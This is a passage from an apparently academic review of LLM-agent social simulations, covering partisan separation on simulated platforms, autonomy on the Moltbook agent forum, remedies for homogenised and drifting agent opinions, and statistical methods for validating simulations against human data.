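Larooij and Törnberg met that last requirement, because they varied the platform and kept the personas fixed. But the personas were so partisan that the platform had little chance to matter. If Carl is told that he hates Democrats, he will probably refuse to follow them whatever order their posts appear in. The most successful redesign raised the share of links across party lines from 8 to 13%, whereas removing a few sentences from the instructions raised it from almost nothing to near the Twitter figures.

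The six changes could therefore affect people more than they affected these agents, because real partisans follow the other side much more often and so seem easier to influence. Researchers could settle the question by repeating all six changes with the reduced personas. If the parties still separated equally under every feed, there would be much stronger evidence that the problem lies in the basic design.

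The finding that a chronological feed spreads attention more evenly is probably more reliable. Ranking by popularity gives popular posts more readers, who can make them even more popular, and this does not depend on the agents' politics. The size of the effect may still depend on how the model reacts to follower counts.

Feed design can strongly affect how agents behave when their personas are less relevant to the outcome. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) described 13,835 agents only by name, age, gender and education, and showed each one 20 feeds of 40 real tweets. News posts received 1.1% of the agents' likes, comments, reposts and follows in ordinary feeds. Adding two news posts at random positions raised the share to 7.6%, and moving the same two posts to the first and third positions raised it to 40.8%.

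The researchers compared the effect of inserting news with the result of an experiment on people. The two effects had the same direction and a similar size relative to the amount of added news, though the match is only approximate because the human experiment measured news watching rather than likes and reposts. The researchers made no such comparison for the much larger effect of position. The model reads all 40 tweets in one prompt and may favour the earliest ones for reasons unrelated to how people scroll.

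### Why agents separate on platforms and converge in debates

The same kind of agent gives way in a debate but appears not to on a platform, partly because the debate studies measure opinions and the platform studies measure links. Carl could move from 4 to 7 on climate change and still follow only Republicans. Michailidis and colleagues asked for the agents' attitudes before the simulation but not after it, and Larooij and Törnberg examined only the network. We therefore do not know whether opinions on these platforms drifted towards the model's default stance.

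The type of decision also matters, and this explanation has the best support. Chang and colleagues found strong separation when models only chose friends, and the agents of Michailidis and colleagues preferred their own party in the questionnaire, before they had met anyone. A constant preference is enough to divide a network. Suppose agents see the same number of posts from each party, and follow 90% of the authors from their own party and 8% of those from the other. Of every 98 links, 8 cross party lines, so the index is (8 − 90)/98 = −0.84. The index stays at that value however long the simulation runs, because agents form new links with the same preference. In a debate, by contrast, each reply can move an opinion further.

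Another possible reason is that the program restates the persona at every step. A debating agent's persona also stays in the prompt, but it competes with a growing transcript of arguments, while on the platform it appears beside ten short posts. This explanation is only partly tested. Michailidis and colleagues showed that the persona's content matters, but they did not vary how often the program repeats it or how much other text surrounds it.

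Finally, agents on these platforms rarely argue with each other. They comment on headlines and repost each other, but nobody answers Carl's objections as Dana does in a debate. Larooij and Törnberg tested exposure to opposing views by showing agents more posts from the other party, but they did not test conversation, so this explanation remains untested. A researcher could add replies to the platform and ask Carl for his climate rating before and after. If his opinion moved but his choice of whom to follow did not, that would largely resolve the apparent conflict between the two kinds of study.

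### A network outside the laboratory

Moltbook, which Matt Schlicht opened on 28 January 2026, is a forum similar to Reddit. Only AI agents are supposed to post, comment and vote there, while their owners can watch. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) describes the usual setup, in which a program called OpenClaw wakes an agent at intervals of at least four hours to read the forum and decide whether to post. The owner can describe the agent's personality in a file called SOUL.md. Within days, agents appeared to have founded a religion about crustaceans and written manifestos against humanity.

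In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) looked for signs that the agents were becoming more alike. They averaged the embeddings of each day's posts. These daily averages soon became almost identical, while individual posts stayed very different from one another. New words and phrases kept replacing old ones. Agents hardly adapted to those they interacted with, no lasting leaders emerged, and there was no consensus about which agents were influential.

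The stable average is weaker evidence of a settled society than it seems. Suppose that any two posts have an average similarity of s, whether or not they come from the same day. If the embeddings all have length 1 and each day has N posts, the similarity between two daily averages is about

s / (s + (1 − s)/N).

With s at only 0.1, this is 0.53 for ten posts a day and 0.999 for 10,000. Many unrelated posts from an unchanging mix of agents would therefore produce both results, even if the agents did not influence each other. The growing number of posts may also explain some of the early rise in stability.

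The lasting variety on Moltbook is more interesting, because simulated populations usually vary too little. But one model normally plays every agent in a simulation, while Moltbook's agents can run on different models with instructions from different owners, so the variety may come from the owners. *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, a 2026 analysis of 179,062 Moltbook agents, similarly attributes the distinct language of Moltbook communities to which agents join them rather than to agents adapting after they arrive.

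The agents also had little opportunity to influence each other. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents for the first month. About 66% of posts received no comments, and only 0.5% of comments replied to another comment. Both agents commented on each other's posts in only 2.9% of pairs. Li, Li and Zhou also blame the lack of a shared memory. In the debates where opinions converged, every agent read everything the others had said, so the absence of consensus on Moltbook does not contradict those experiments.

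Feng and colleagues found some signs of social behaviour. When automated posts for trading a token flooded the forum, agents complained about them, even in communities the posts had not reached. Feng and colleagues also found that agents posted more after their most popular post than before it, and interpreted this as a response to reward. That interpretation conflicts with Li, Li and Zhou's finding that agents ignored feedback. An agent's most popular post may have come early, while the forum was attracting the most attention, in which case most of its other posts would have come later regardless of reward.

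The agents' posts also had little to do with the personas they declared. Only 5.8% of posts passed a threshold for matching their author's description, and 5% of random pairings would also pass it. On the simulated platforms, by contrast, agents followed their personas too closely. However, an agent's public description may differ from its private instructions in SOUL.md, much as a biography differs from a private persona in the experiment by Michailidis and colleagues. The token posts, which made up 57% of all posts in the data, would also not match most descriptions.

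### How many agents acted alone

The most serious problem is that people could direct the agents or post in their names. Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* reports that security researchers found about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents. Li tried to use timing to separate agents' independent posts from those influenced by people. An agent that runs on a schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person can give it instructions at any time. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their average. It is 0 for an agent that posts every four hours, and 1.3 for gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours.

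Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li counts as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1, which Li counts as influenced by people. None of six widely reported phenomena, such as the religion and the manifestos, began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments.

A 44-hour shutdown provided a test, because owners had to reconnect their agents by hand afterwards. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing. Li compares this with 36.9% overall, but comparing it with the 54.8% among agents with enough posts to classify suggests a smaller difference. The test shows that attentive owners tend to have agents with irregular timing, but it doesn't show that the owners wrote the posts.

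Regular timing is too strict a test of autonomy. If an agent wakes on schedule but posts with probability p each time, the coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts is √(1 − p). An agent that posts at half of its wake-ups scores 0.71 without any human help, and it must post at more than three quarters of them to score below 0.5. Li's 15.3% is therefore probably too low. A high score also doesn't prove that a person was involved. *Form Without Function* (2026) examined the 100 most active agents that were still posting and found irregular timing in 99, although many acted more than once a minute. One had a typical gap of 0.012 seconds between actions, too fast for a person.

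The most famous posts are poor evidence of what agents do by themselves, but we can't tell how many agents were independent. It would help to repeat the measurements of variety and influence for only the most regular agents, and then separately for agents that run on the same model. Political opinions would need their own measurement, since none of these results shows whether the agents drifted left or right.

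*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed over 4 million posts on Moltbook and found that activity and popularity were distributed about as unequally as in human communities. Yet Moltbook's agents rarely hold conversations. Larooij and Törnberg's simulated platform also reproduced unequal attention, but the Moltbook evidence suggests that such a match does little to validate individual agents as models of people.

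Activity on Moltbook peaked in the second week and then declined, according to *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026). That week included 9 February, when token posts made up 96% of that day's posts. In March, the Associated Press's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it's acquiring Moltbook* (2026) reported the sale of the network to Meta, which still runs it.

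## Attempts to correct the agents: prompts, personas and training

Most remedies add something to the agents, such as an instruction, a life story or further training, but Michailidis and colleagues brought their simulated network closer to Twitter by deleting sentences from the personas. Most remedies are meant to restore variety, and a smaller number to stop agents from drifting towards the default stance. Few address role exaggeration directly, although Bang and colleagues did so by giving each persona lasting disagreements with its party's positions. Sycophancy has received the least attention, and when Kong and colleagues reduced it, their agents' conversations narrowed as before.

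A remedy that works in its original experiment can still fail on other questions, in other populations or once the agents start talking to each other, and few researchers have tested remedies under all three conditions.

### One sentence about a job

Designers of simulations often lengthen the personas and add more interaction at the same time, which makes it hard to tell which change made the answers more varied. Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, varied the two separately. Seven chat models answered 100 open-ended questions that real users had put to a chatbot, on subjects such as religion, gender politics and economic systems. The personas described the same 20 invented people at increasing length:

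- no persona;
- an occupation, such as "You are an elementary school teacher";
- the occupation with a name, age, race, gender and location;
- all of this with education, income, marital status, religion and political leaning;
- all of this with a life story of about 150 words.

At each level, the agents gave a single answer, answered three times in an interview with neutral follow-up questions, or took part in a three-round discussion among five agents.

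Another model extracted the separate opinions from the replies, and a program converted each into an embedding. Yao's main measure of diversity is the mean pairwise distance between the n opinions,

MPD = (2 / (n(n − 1))) · Σ [1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)],

where eᵢ and eⱼ are the embeddings of two opinions and the sum covers every pair. If three opinions have similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, their distances are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6, and the mean is 0.4.

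The occupation alone produced most of the total gain in diversity on most models. Adding the name, age and other basic details reduced diversity on three of the seven models, and the next level of detail changed the distance by only 0.004 on average. Life stories helped a little. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0, telling the model to consider diverse perspectives and listing demographic categories all had negligible effects. Assigning a personality, such as analytical and cautious, produced about 37% of the gain from assigning an occupation.

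The comparison slightly overstates how much the occupations helped. Without a persona, the model received the same prompt 20 times, whereas the occupations made the prompts differ. Any difference between prompts might have helped, and Yao also suggests that distinguishing the agents matters more than describing them fully. The measured distance between statements depends on subject matter as well as opinion. If a teacher mentions classrooms and a farmer mentions harvests, their statements will be further apart even if both support the same policy. Opposing statements such as "Immigration helps the economy" and "immigration harms the economy" can have similar embeddings.

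Yao measured how widely the agents' opinions ranged, but not whether each opinion was as common among the agents as it is among people. Agents that caricature people could therefore score higher on this measure than real people would.

Interviews and discussions produced largely different opinions. On average, 79% of the groups of similar opinions found in one had no close match in the other, compared with about 30% between two random halves of the single answers given without personas. Yao therefore recommends running both and merging the results. The 30% baseline is probably too low, because answers without personas resemble each other more. When Yao randomly divided 20 personas into four sets, 59 to 82% of each set's categories were missing from another set, even though all the personas interacted in the same way.

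Discussion also removed much of the benefit of personas. Compared with no persona, the fullest persona increased the number of distinct categories by 82% in interviews and 46% in single answers, but by only 15% in discussions. A researcher who checks the variety of personas before a debate may therefore overestimate how much of that variety will remain during it. Telling the agents to disagree did not increase the mean distance compared with a neutral prompt.

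### Asking for the whole distribution

Another approach is to request several answers at once. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, start from a possible cause of lost variety in the ratings that developers use for preference training. In 6,874 pairs of replies with equal ratings for correctness, people tended to rate the reply that a base model considered more probable as more helpful. Let α be the weight that raters give to such typical text, and β the strength with which training keeps the new model close to the base model. Among replies that are otherwise equally good, training then produces

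p_new ∝ p_base^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β.

Suppose a base model gives three equally good answers probabilities of 60, 30 and 10%. With γ at 3, these become about 89, 11 and 0.4%, which shows how a mild preference for familiar text can nearly eliminate minority answers. The ratings are imperfect evidence of such a preference, since typical text may also be clearer.

Verbalized sampling asks the model for, say, five possible replies with a probability for each, and a program then selects one. A model asked for a single joke typically gives its most typical one, but when asked for several jokes with probabilities, it typically lists different ones. In creative writing, this method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as ordinary prompting. In a 70-billion-parameter model that had undergone preference training, verbalized sampling preserved 67% of the base model's diversity, compared with 24%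 for ordinary prompts.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the method in conversation, using 200 dialogues from an experiment in which one person asked another to donate to charity. A model played the person being asked, with that participant's persona, and GPT-4.1 played the persuader. The simulated donations were distributed more like the real ones when the model considered several replies at each turn. With this method, GPT-4.1 matched a small Llama model that the researchers had fine-tuned on 739 of the human dialogues. The simulated replies were still more complex than people's. The results are evidence that the gain can last through an interaction, although deciding on a donation is quite different from defending a political opinion.

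The stated probabilities may matter less than the request for many answers. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible answers to simple questions when a plain prompt asked for all of them and allowed up to 100. Also asking for probabilities reduced coverage to 87.2%. With the instructions in the system prompt, coverage was 76.3% without probabilities and 77.6% with them. However, a plain list does not show how common each answer should be, and a simulated population needs that information.

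Özkan (2026), in *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, builds a population from such probabilities:

1. A program turns the survey answers of 2,414 real people in Turkey into character descriptions. No language model invents the details.
2. The model receives one request for the share of the population that would choose each option.
3. If the answers are too spread out, a numerical correction narrows the distribution without changing its mean.
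4. The program assigns an answer to each character by combining the population shares with how well each option suits that character.

For a new question, the model needs only one request, however many characters there are. Özkan compared the resulting distributions with the pooled choices of 40 characters who each answered separately, in four scenarios with five runs each. The most popular option received 69% of the separate choices, but 36% in the distributions the model stated directly. Entropy, another measure of spread, was 0.77 for the separate choices and 1.46 for the stated distributions, equivalent to about 2.2 and 4.3 equally popular options. Both results came from the model, so this test alone does not show which is closer to people's choices.

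The results were more mixed when compared with human survey answers. Verbalized sampling raised Özkan's accuracy score, 100 · (1 − TVD), by about 7 to 10 points on three models. But it also raised the standard deviation from 0.40–0.56 of the human value to 1.26–1.37, so the answers went from varying too little to varying too much. The numerical correction reduced the ratio to 1.11 and added 2.1 points of accuracy, but researchers need human answers to know how much correction to apply. Changing the temperature between 0.3 and 1.3 again made almost no difference, because it adds randomness to each persona's answer without making personas differ from each other.

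Some of the accuracy may also come from memorization. The model's stated distribution came within a TVD of 0.051 of the result of a past Turkish election, which was probably in its training data. When characters voted separately based on their values, the largest party received 88.0% of the vote, compared with 42.6% in the real election. Özkan also changed details in the prompts to test whether the model reasoned about them. A relevant change moved the average opinion by 1.13 points on a ten-point scale, less than the 1.49 points from an irrelevant change. Predictions for subgroups were no more accurate than using the national distribution.

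The evidence was better on new questions, where descriptions built from five values predicted ten other attitudes 2.9 to 3.6 points more accurately than demographics alone. The gains carried over less well to behaviour. In a flight-booking task, 80% of the simulated customers chose the cheapest option, although richer customers chose comfort more often.

Even if the right share of characters gives each answer to every question, the population may be unrealistic, because the characters' answers on climate and taxes could still be too closely linked. The method also only sets each character's answers before any conversation. It could give a debate realistic opening opinions, but if Carl and Dana then converse in the usual way, the model's attractor can still move them both.

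### Agents that check themselves

Piao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Bots Meet Large Language Model*, tried to reduce that movement with prompts. For each of nine political topics, they created 500 agents, 100 at each of five positions from left (−2) to right (+2). They paired agents that held the same position. One agent in each pair wrote a message to persuade the other of the opinion they already shared, and the agent that read it then reported its opinion again.

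Their measure counts how many steps the reader moves from its assigned position:

d(m) = Σ |m − n| · P(m → n),

where m is the assigned position, n a possible position afterwards, and P the share of agents that make that move. If half of the agents assigned +2 stay there and half move to 0, d is 1. The researchers then average over the five starting positions.

Their remedy has two parts, inspired by the psychologist Albert Bandura's social learning theory. For self-regulation, an agent checks whether its thoughts or message fit its opinion. For example, it judges whether the message is persuasive enough and rewrites it if not. For role-model learning, the prompt supplies ten reasons that people typically give for holding the agent's opinion, so a sceptical Carl would receive ten arguments for scepticism before responding.

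The table shows the average movement before and after the remedy on four topics, and the average reduction across all nine.

| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 8B | GLM-4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1.47 → 1.31 | 0.84 → 0.58 | 1.07 → 0.98 |
| Death penalty | 1.19 → 1.13 | 0.68 → 0.45 | 0.94 → 0.63 |
| Immigration | 0.97 → 0.85 | 0.55 → 0.27 | 0.66 → 0.44 |
| Same-sex marriage | 1.40 → 1.32 | 0.77 → 0.54 | 1.04 → 0.69 |
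| Average reduction, nine topics | 14% | 34% | 30% |

The reductions ranged from 4.89% for GPT-3.5 on the death penalty to 51.26% for Llama on immigration. The remaining bias was still large on climate change, where GPT-3.5 agents moved an average of 1.31 steps even after the remedy. The average would be 1.4 if every agent ended at "moderate left" and 1.6 if they all answered at random.

The measure counts leftward and rightward shifts equally. Before the remedy, right-leaning agents shifted further than left-leaning ones, but the published reductions do not show whether that gap closed. An agent that never changed its opinion would get a perfect score of zero, even though people sometimes change theirs. Piao and colleagues had no human benchmark for how much agents should realistically shift.

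The remedy worked to some extent on all nine topics, but each new topic needs its own list of reasons for every position. The researchers tested it after only one message, from an agent with the same opinion, so Carl could still give way to Dana after several rounds. He could also become more like other Republican agents, since every agent with his position receives the same ten arguments.

### Training party negotiators

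Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026), in *Digital Pantheon*, built party positions into the model itself. They simulated the coalition talks that followed the 2019 election in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium. They used three versions of Gemma 3 27B to represent the nationalist N-VA, the Christian democratic CD&V and the liberal Open Vld.

A model used each passage of a party's manifesto to write questions that a citizen might ask, each with an answer in the party's voice and a rejected answer that was noncommittal or came from an opposing ideology. The researchers fine-tuned each version on the party's answers, then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train it to prefer those answers to the rejected ones. During the talks, a search program supplied up to five relevant manifesto passages at every turn.

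The negotiations covered 22 policy areas, with four rounds in each. The N-VA version also acted as formateur, the broker who drafts the agreement, and was told to be neutral in that role. Over three simulations, 45.8% of the resulting provisions at least partly matched the real coalition agreement, but only 9.9% matched fully. The share that matched at least partly was 53% for provisions that the researchers' software traced unchanged to a manifesto, 59% for compromises that combined several manifesto passages, and 25% for provisions that the agents had invented during the debate. Many of the invented provisions contained made-up budgets, deadlines or institutions.

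These figures do not show that training made the agents hold their positions. Van Mulders and colleagues did not compare the trained agents with agents that had only a prompt, or test the effects of fine-tuning, DPO and manifesto search separately. In preliminary trials, an untrained formateur favoured moderate parties while a party-trained one preserved the stronger parties' leverage, but the paper includes no measurements of this. The real parties drew on the same manifestos, and Gemma's training data may have included the 2019 agreement, so some matches would be likely even without realistic bargaining. Another language model did the grading, and the researchers had not yet checked its labels against human experts.

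Perhaps a negotiator should defend a manifesto consistently, but ordinary voters usually don't. If researchers trained Carl on a complete Republican platform, he might resist drift but become a caricature. The experiment also covered only Flemish parties in the 2019 election, so it provides little evidence about other elections. A new party would need its own manifesto and training.

### Training on survey answers

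Survey answers are better training material for a model that has to represent voters. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) introduced SubPOP, a dataset 6.5 times larger than earlier collections of its kind. The model learns how a group's answers divide between the options, rather than one correct answer to each question. This reduced the Wasserstein distance between predicted and human answers by 32 to 46% compared with the best alternatives. A reduction of that size would lower a distance of 0.27, like the one between the Democrats and the model that always chose option 1 in the earlier example, to between 0.15 and 0.18.

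The amount of data matters. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, trained four small instruction-tuned models on answers to the GSS, ANES and World Values Survey. They measured variety by the probability that two independently drawn answers are the same,

C = Σ p(a)²,

where p(a) is the share choosing answer a. Dividing the model's C by the human one gives a ratio R. An R of 1 means that the model's answers are as varied as people's, and a larger value means that they vary too little. If people divide 50/30/10/10% between four options, C is 0.36. A model that always chose the same option would have a C of 1 and an R of about 2.8.

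Before training, three models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started close to 1, but training on a small number of human answers made it less varied and raised its median ratio to 2.22 on the GSS. Beyond about 3,000 training examples, the median for every combination of model and survey was within 10% of 1.

Skobelev and colleagues also proved that the difference between the human and simulated values of C cannot exceed

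√D(p‖q),

where D is the divergence defined earlier, p the distribution of human answers and q the model's. Fine-tuning reduces this divergence when the model learns the human distribution better, so the variety must eventually become right too. The reverse does not follow. Answers divided 50/30/10/10% and 10/10/30/50% have the same C, so a model could exchange the Democrats' opinions for the Republicans' and still have a perfect R of 1.

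The gains held for respondents whose answers the researchers had kept out of training. For new questions, Skobelev and colleagues cite Xie and colleagues (2026), who found that training one model on 1,000 records made its answers to surveys outside the training data more realistic overall. However, matching real answers better on individual questions does not necessarily correct the excessive correlations between a simulated person's opinions.

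Neither training study had agents debate. A model trained to choose survey options realistically may still argue like an assistant, and its opinions may then drift as before. The closest evidence comes from Brockers and colleagues, who changed the attractor by fine-tuning on people's messages instead of their survey answers. By contrast, training models to play literary characters made simulated populations narrower, so what a model is trained on seems to matter as much as whether it is trained.

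### Starting from a base model

Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, argues that much of the trouble comes from asking an assistant to play somebody else, and that the "mixture of voices" in a base model is a better starting point. Let u be what a person says in context c, and z the unknown characteristics of that person. Then

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) · p(z | c) dz.

The formula adds up the replies of possible writers, weighted by how likely each is in that context. Instruction tuning narrows this mixture to helpful, polite replies.

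In tests on seven model families and five collections of conversations, base models predicted people's next messages better than their tuned versions and produced more varied text. The better prediction is unsurprising, because base models are trained to predict the next piece of text. They also better reproduced how people ask, answer and respond, a finding that is more useful for simulation.

Kang gives a base model a persona using life stories that base models write in response to open questions such as "Tell me about yourself". Kang asks each simulated person about age, income and other traits, and matches the stories to real survey respondents. The base model then answers the survey as a continuation of the story. On Pew surveys, these personas produced answers closer to people's than earlier kinds of persona did, including for under-represented groups. With longer stories, the simulated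 partisans also reproduced people's exaggerated beliefs about how the other party sees them.

The remaining gap is large. *SYNTHIA* (Rahimzadeh, Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues, 2025) compared these life stories with stories a model wrote from real people's posts on the social network Bluesky. Base models answered two Pew surveys using each set of stories. The table includes a human comparison as a guide to the best achievable result. Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently people answer related questions.

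| | Distance, survey 1 | Distance, survey 2 | Alpha, survey 1 | Alpha, survey 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written life stories | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Stories from Bluesky posts | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| People | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

The real posts helped somewhat on the second survey. They also reduced contradictions, which a model checking the texts found in 63% of the purely model-written stories and 18% of those based on posts. But the answers were still about five times as far from the human distribution as the human comparison was. They were also too loosely connected to one another, the opposite fault to the one Bang and colleagues found in instruction-tuned models. Base models may avoid turning everyone into an ideologue partly because the people they simulate are inconsistent.

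Rahimzadeh and colleagues matched their personas to the surveys' demographics, but people who post on Bluesky may still differ politically from others of the same age and education. Tests by Hu and colleagues also showed that base models are not always better at predicting how a group's answers divide.

For conversations, Kang proposes having a base model write several possible replies and an instruction-tuned model select one without rewriting it. This preserves more variety than having the tuned model write the reply, but the selection could still favour the assistant's own views. If Carl's base model wrote one sceptical and one conciliatory reply about climate policy, a tuned model that regularly chose the conciliatory one would bring back the default stance.

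Kumarappan and Mujoo found that base models also give in to mistaken peers. Replacing an assistant with a base model may therefore make the opening opinions in a debate more varied without making the agents better at keeping them.

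## Checking and correcting simulations with human data

All of these remedies change the simulation, but only a comparison with people can show whether a change made it more accurate. Survey researchers can compare simulated and human answers question by question. Comparison is much harder when the simulated agents argue or choose whom to follow, and many researchers who build such simulations have settled for weaker evidence.

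### Believable agents

Carl's debate with Dana may read like a real argument between neighbours and still end at a rating that a real person like Carl would not give. In *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) judge such simulations by an older standard, operational validity, which requires a model's output to be accurate enough for the model's purpose. To validate a simulation of feed algorithms, for example, researchers need evidence about how agents share posts and choose whom to follow, rather than evidence that their posts sound human.

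The review covers 35 studies with interacting agents. Of these, 22 relied mainly on subjective checks, and 15 used no other kind. In these checks, researchers asked people or another language model whether the agents seemed plausible, or argued that the outcome resembled a familiar social pattern. About half of the studies included some objective comparison with outside data. Most relied on a single run, although the same simulation can end differently each time. One person classified all the studies, so the counts are somewhat uncertain.

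People are poor judges of plausibility, since untrained raters struggle to tell generated text from human text even when a statistical comparison finds clear differences. A language model that grades another model's agents may share their faults. Reproducing a familiar pattern is weak evidence that a simulation is accurate, because the model's training data probably describes it. A simulation can also produce the right pattern for the wrong reason. On Larooij and Törnberg's own platform, the parties separated largely because of a few sentences in the personas.

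Larooij and Törnberg partly attribute the single runs to cost. In their example, 100 agents each interact ten times per step for 100 steps, which takes 100,000 model calls. At June 2025 prices, one run cost $5 on OpenAI's cheapest model and $100 on GPT-4.1. Testing ten values of each of two settings, with ten runs per combination, takes 1,000 runs and costs $5,000 or $100,000. The review puts the second figure at half a million dollars, which does not follow from its own prices. But ten runs of one fixed design would cost only $50 to $1,000, so cost is a weak reason for reporting just one.

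### Effects that people did not show

Comparison with human experiments is a more demanding check, but a high success rate can mislead. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) repeated 156 psychology and management experiments with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* The models reproduced 73 to 81% of the main effects and 46 to 63% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. The models did markedly worse on studies of race, gender and ethics. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study* presents the work as evidence of "a high level of consistency" with human results.

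However, where the original studies had found no significant effect, the models produced one in 68 to 83% of cases. Suppose a researcher tests 100 hypotheses that hold for people and 100 that do not. At the midpoints of these ranges, the models would produce significant results for about 77 of the first group and 76 of the second. A significant synthetic result would therefore raise the probability that a hypothesis is true barely above the initial 50%. This calculation is rough because it ignores the direction of the effects, which the models may well get right, and treats every null result in the human studies as a true absence of an effect.

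Some of those null results may be small effects that the human studies missed. For example, if the average ratings of two groups of 200 people differ by 2 points, with a standard deviation of 20, the standard error of the difference is 20 · √(2/200) = 2. The difference is one standard error, which is not significant. If simulated people show the same 2-point difference but have a standard deviation of 8, the standard error is 0.8, so the difference is 2.5 standard errors and significant. Cui and colleagues accept that cleaner data may explain part of their result, but they also warn of exaggerated effects, since the models' effect sizes were two to three times the human ones. Homogenisation can produce both the extra significant results and the larger effect sizes, because standardised effects grow when the answers vary too little.

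Statistical significance is a poor test for synthetic data. A researcher can simulate as many participants as the budget allows, and with enough of them any nonzero difference becomes significant.

### 252 ways to simulate the same people

Researchers also have to choose a model, a temperature, the facts in each persona and the order of the questions. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) tested how much such choices matter. The human data came from 85 people who had completed two questionnaires, one on whether people generally get what they deserve and one on their gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. Cummins simulated all 85 people using 252 combinations of nine models, several temperature or reasoning-effort settings, three amounts of demographic detail and three ways of presenting the questions.

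Among the real people, scores on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.26. The simulated correlations ranged from −0.26 to 0.71, so a researcher could have reported a negative relationship, a strong positive one or none. The most accurate combination used GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1 and gave 0.24. With everything else unchanged, a temperature of 0.5 gave 0.00 and 1.5 gave −0.18.

Part of this variation is due to chance, because Cummins ran each combination only once on a small sample. If the 232 combinations with usable results were instead 232 independent samples of 85 people from a population with a true correlation of 0.26, the lowest and highest estimates would typically be around −0.04 and 0.52. The observed range is clearly wider, so the choices matter, but the fall from 0.24 to 0.00 could easily be due to chance.

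No single combination was best. How well a combination matched the spread of answers on one questionnaire barely predicted how well it did so on the other (r = 0.12). Going by the paper's definition of its scores, combinations that ranked people more accurately on the first questionnaire tended to make larger errors in the correlation between the two questionnaires. The published version, *The Threat of Analytic Flexibility in Using Large Language Models*, also re-examines one of the original silicon-sample studies by Argyle and colleagues. Across 66 alternative set-ups, the match between the human and synthetic patterns of association ranged from r = 0.23 to r = 0.84.

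Small choices can matter even more when agents interact. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* tests this with ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Ye and colleagues wrote the same persona, a strategic player who wants the highest payoff, as a paragraph, a list and a table, and ran each version 30 times. Changing the format shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points, but the same change shifted another model's rate by 1 point, so testing one model doesn't show how sensitive another will be.

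Cummins recommends a specification curve, which plots the results of every defensible combination of choices in order of size and marks the choices behind each result. Crainic, Yee and Koh apply this idea to prompts in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, using six models and three questions from the 2024 ANES, and calculate how much of the variation each choice explains. Cummins also suggests that researchers register their final set-up in advance, along with the set-ups they tried and rejected. Neither practice makes the answers accurate. A result can be stable across 252 combinations and still be wrong if they all share the same default stance.

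### Correcting an average

If researchers can measure a simulation's error, they can subtract it using a statistical method called prediction-powered inference. David Broska's Mixed Subjects Design applies this method to studies that combine human and simulated participants. *Validating language models as study participants*, by Jessica Hullman, contrasts this kind of correction with the usual practice of showing that a model matches people on a few tasks and then trusting it on similar ones.

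In an invented example, researchers simulate a large representative sample of a country, and the simulated answers to a question average 62 out of 100. They also ask 500 real people, chosen at random from the same population, and simulate those 500 in the same way. The real answers average 54 and the simulated ones average 60. The simulation is therefore 6 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 62 − 6 = 56.

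The same estimate can be written as

estimate = H + λ(S_all − S_500),

where H is the human average, S_all and S_500 are the synthetic averages for the whole sample and for the 500, and λ is 1. That gives 54 + (62 − 60) = 56. In this form, the simulation contributes only one piece of information, that the 500 people happen to score 2 points lower than the population they came from. The weight λ sets how far to trust it. Any weight fixed in advance gives the right answer on average, so λ affects only the precision.

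The best weight depends on ρ, the correlation between people's answers and those of their own simulations. If both vary equally and the synthetic sample is very large, the variance of the estimate is

(σ²/500) · (1 − 2λρ + λ²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the answers. This is smallest when λ = ρ, and the expression in the second bracket is then 1 − ρ². For digital twins on unfamiliar questions, ρ was about 0.2. The largest possible cut in variance is therefore 0.2², or 4%, which makes the 500 people worth 500/0.96 ≈ 521. All the simulated respondents together add as much information as 21 real ones, and the estimate becomes 54 + 0.2 · 2 = 54.4 instead of 56.

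| Correlation (ρ) | Cut in variance at the best weight | Extra respondents, best weight | Extra respondents, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 21 | −188 |
| 0.4 | 16% | 95 | −83 |
| 0.6 | 36% | 281 | 125 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 889 | 750 |

The last column shows the effect of subtracting the whole error. With a correlation of 0.2, this full correction increases the variance by 60%, so researchers would have done better to ignore the simulation and report 54. In real applications so far, according to Hullman, the effective sample size has grown by at most about 15%, even with far more simulated people than real ones. In the formula, a 15% gain corresponds to a correlation of about 0.36.

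The correction makes the choice of set-up less risky, because a badly chosen model or temperature lowers ρ and makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it away from the human average. The 500 people must be a random sample of the population that the simulation represents, and researchers should not use the same 500 to search for the prompt that gives the answer they want.

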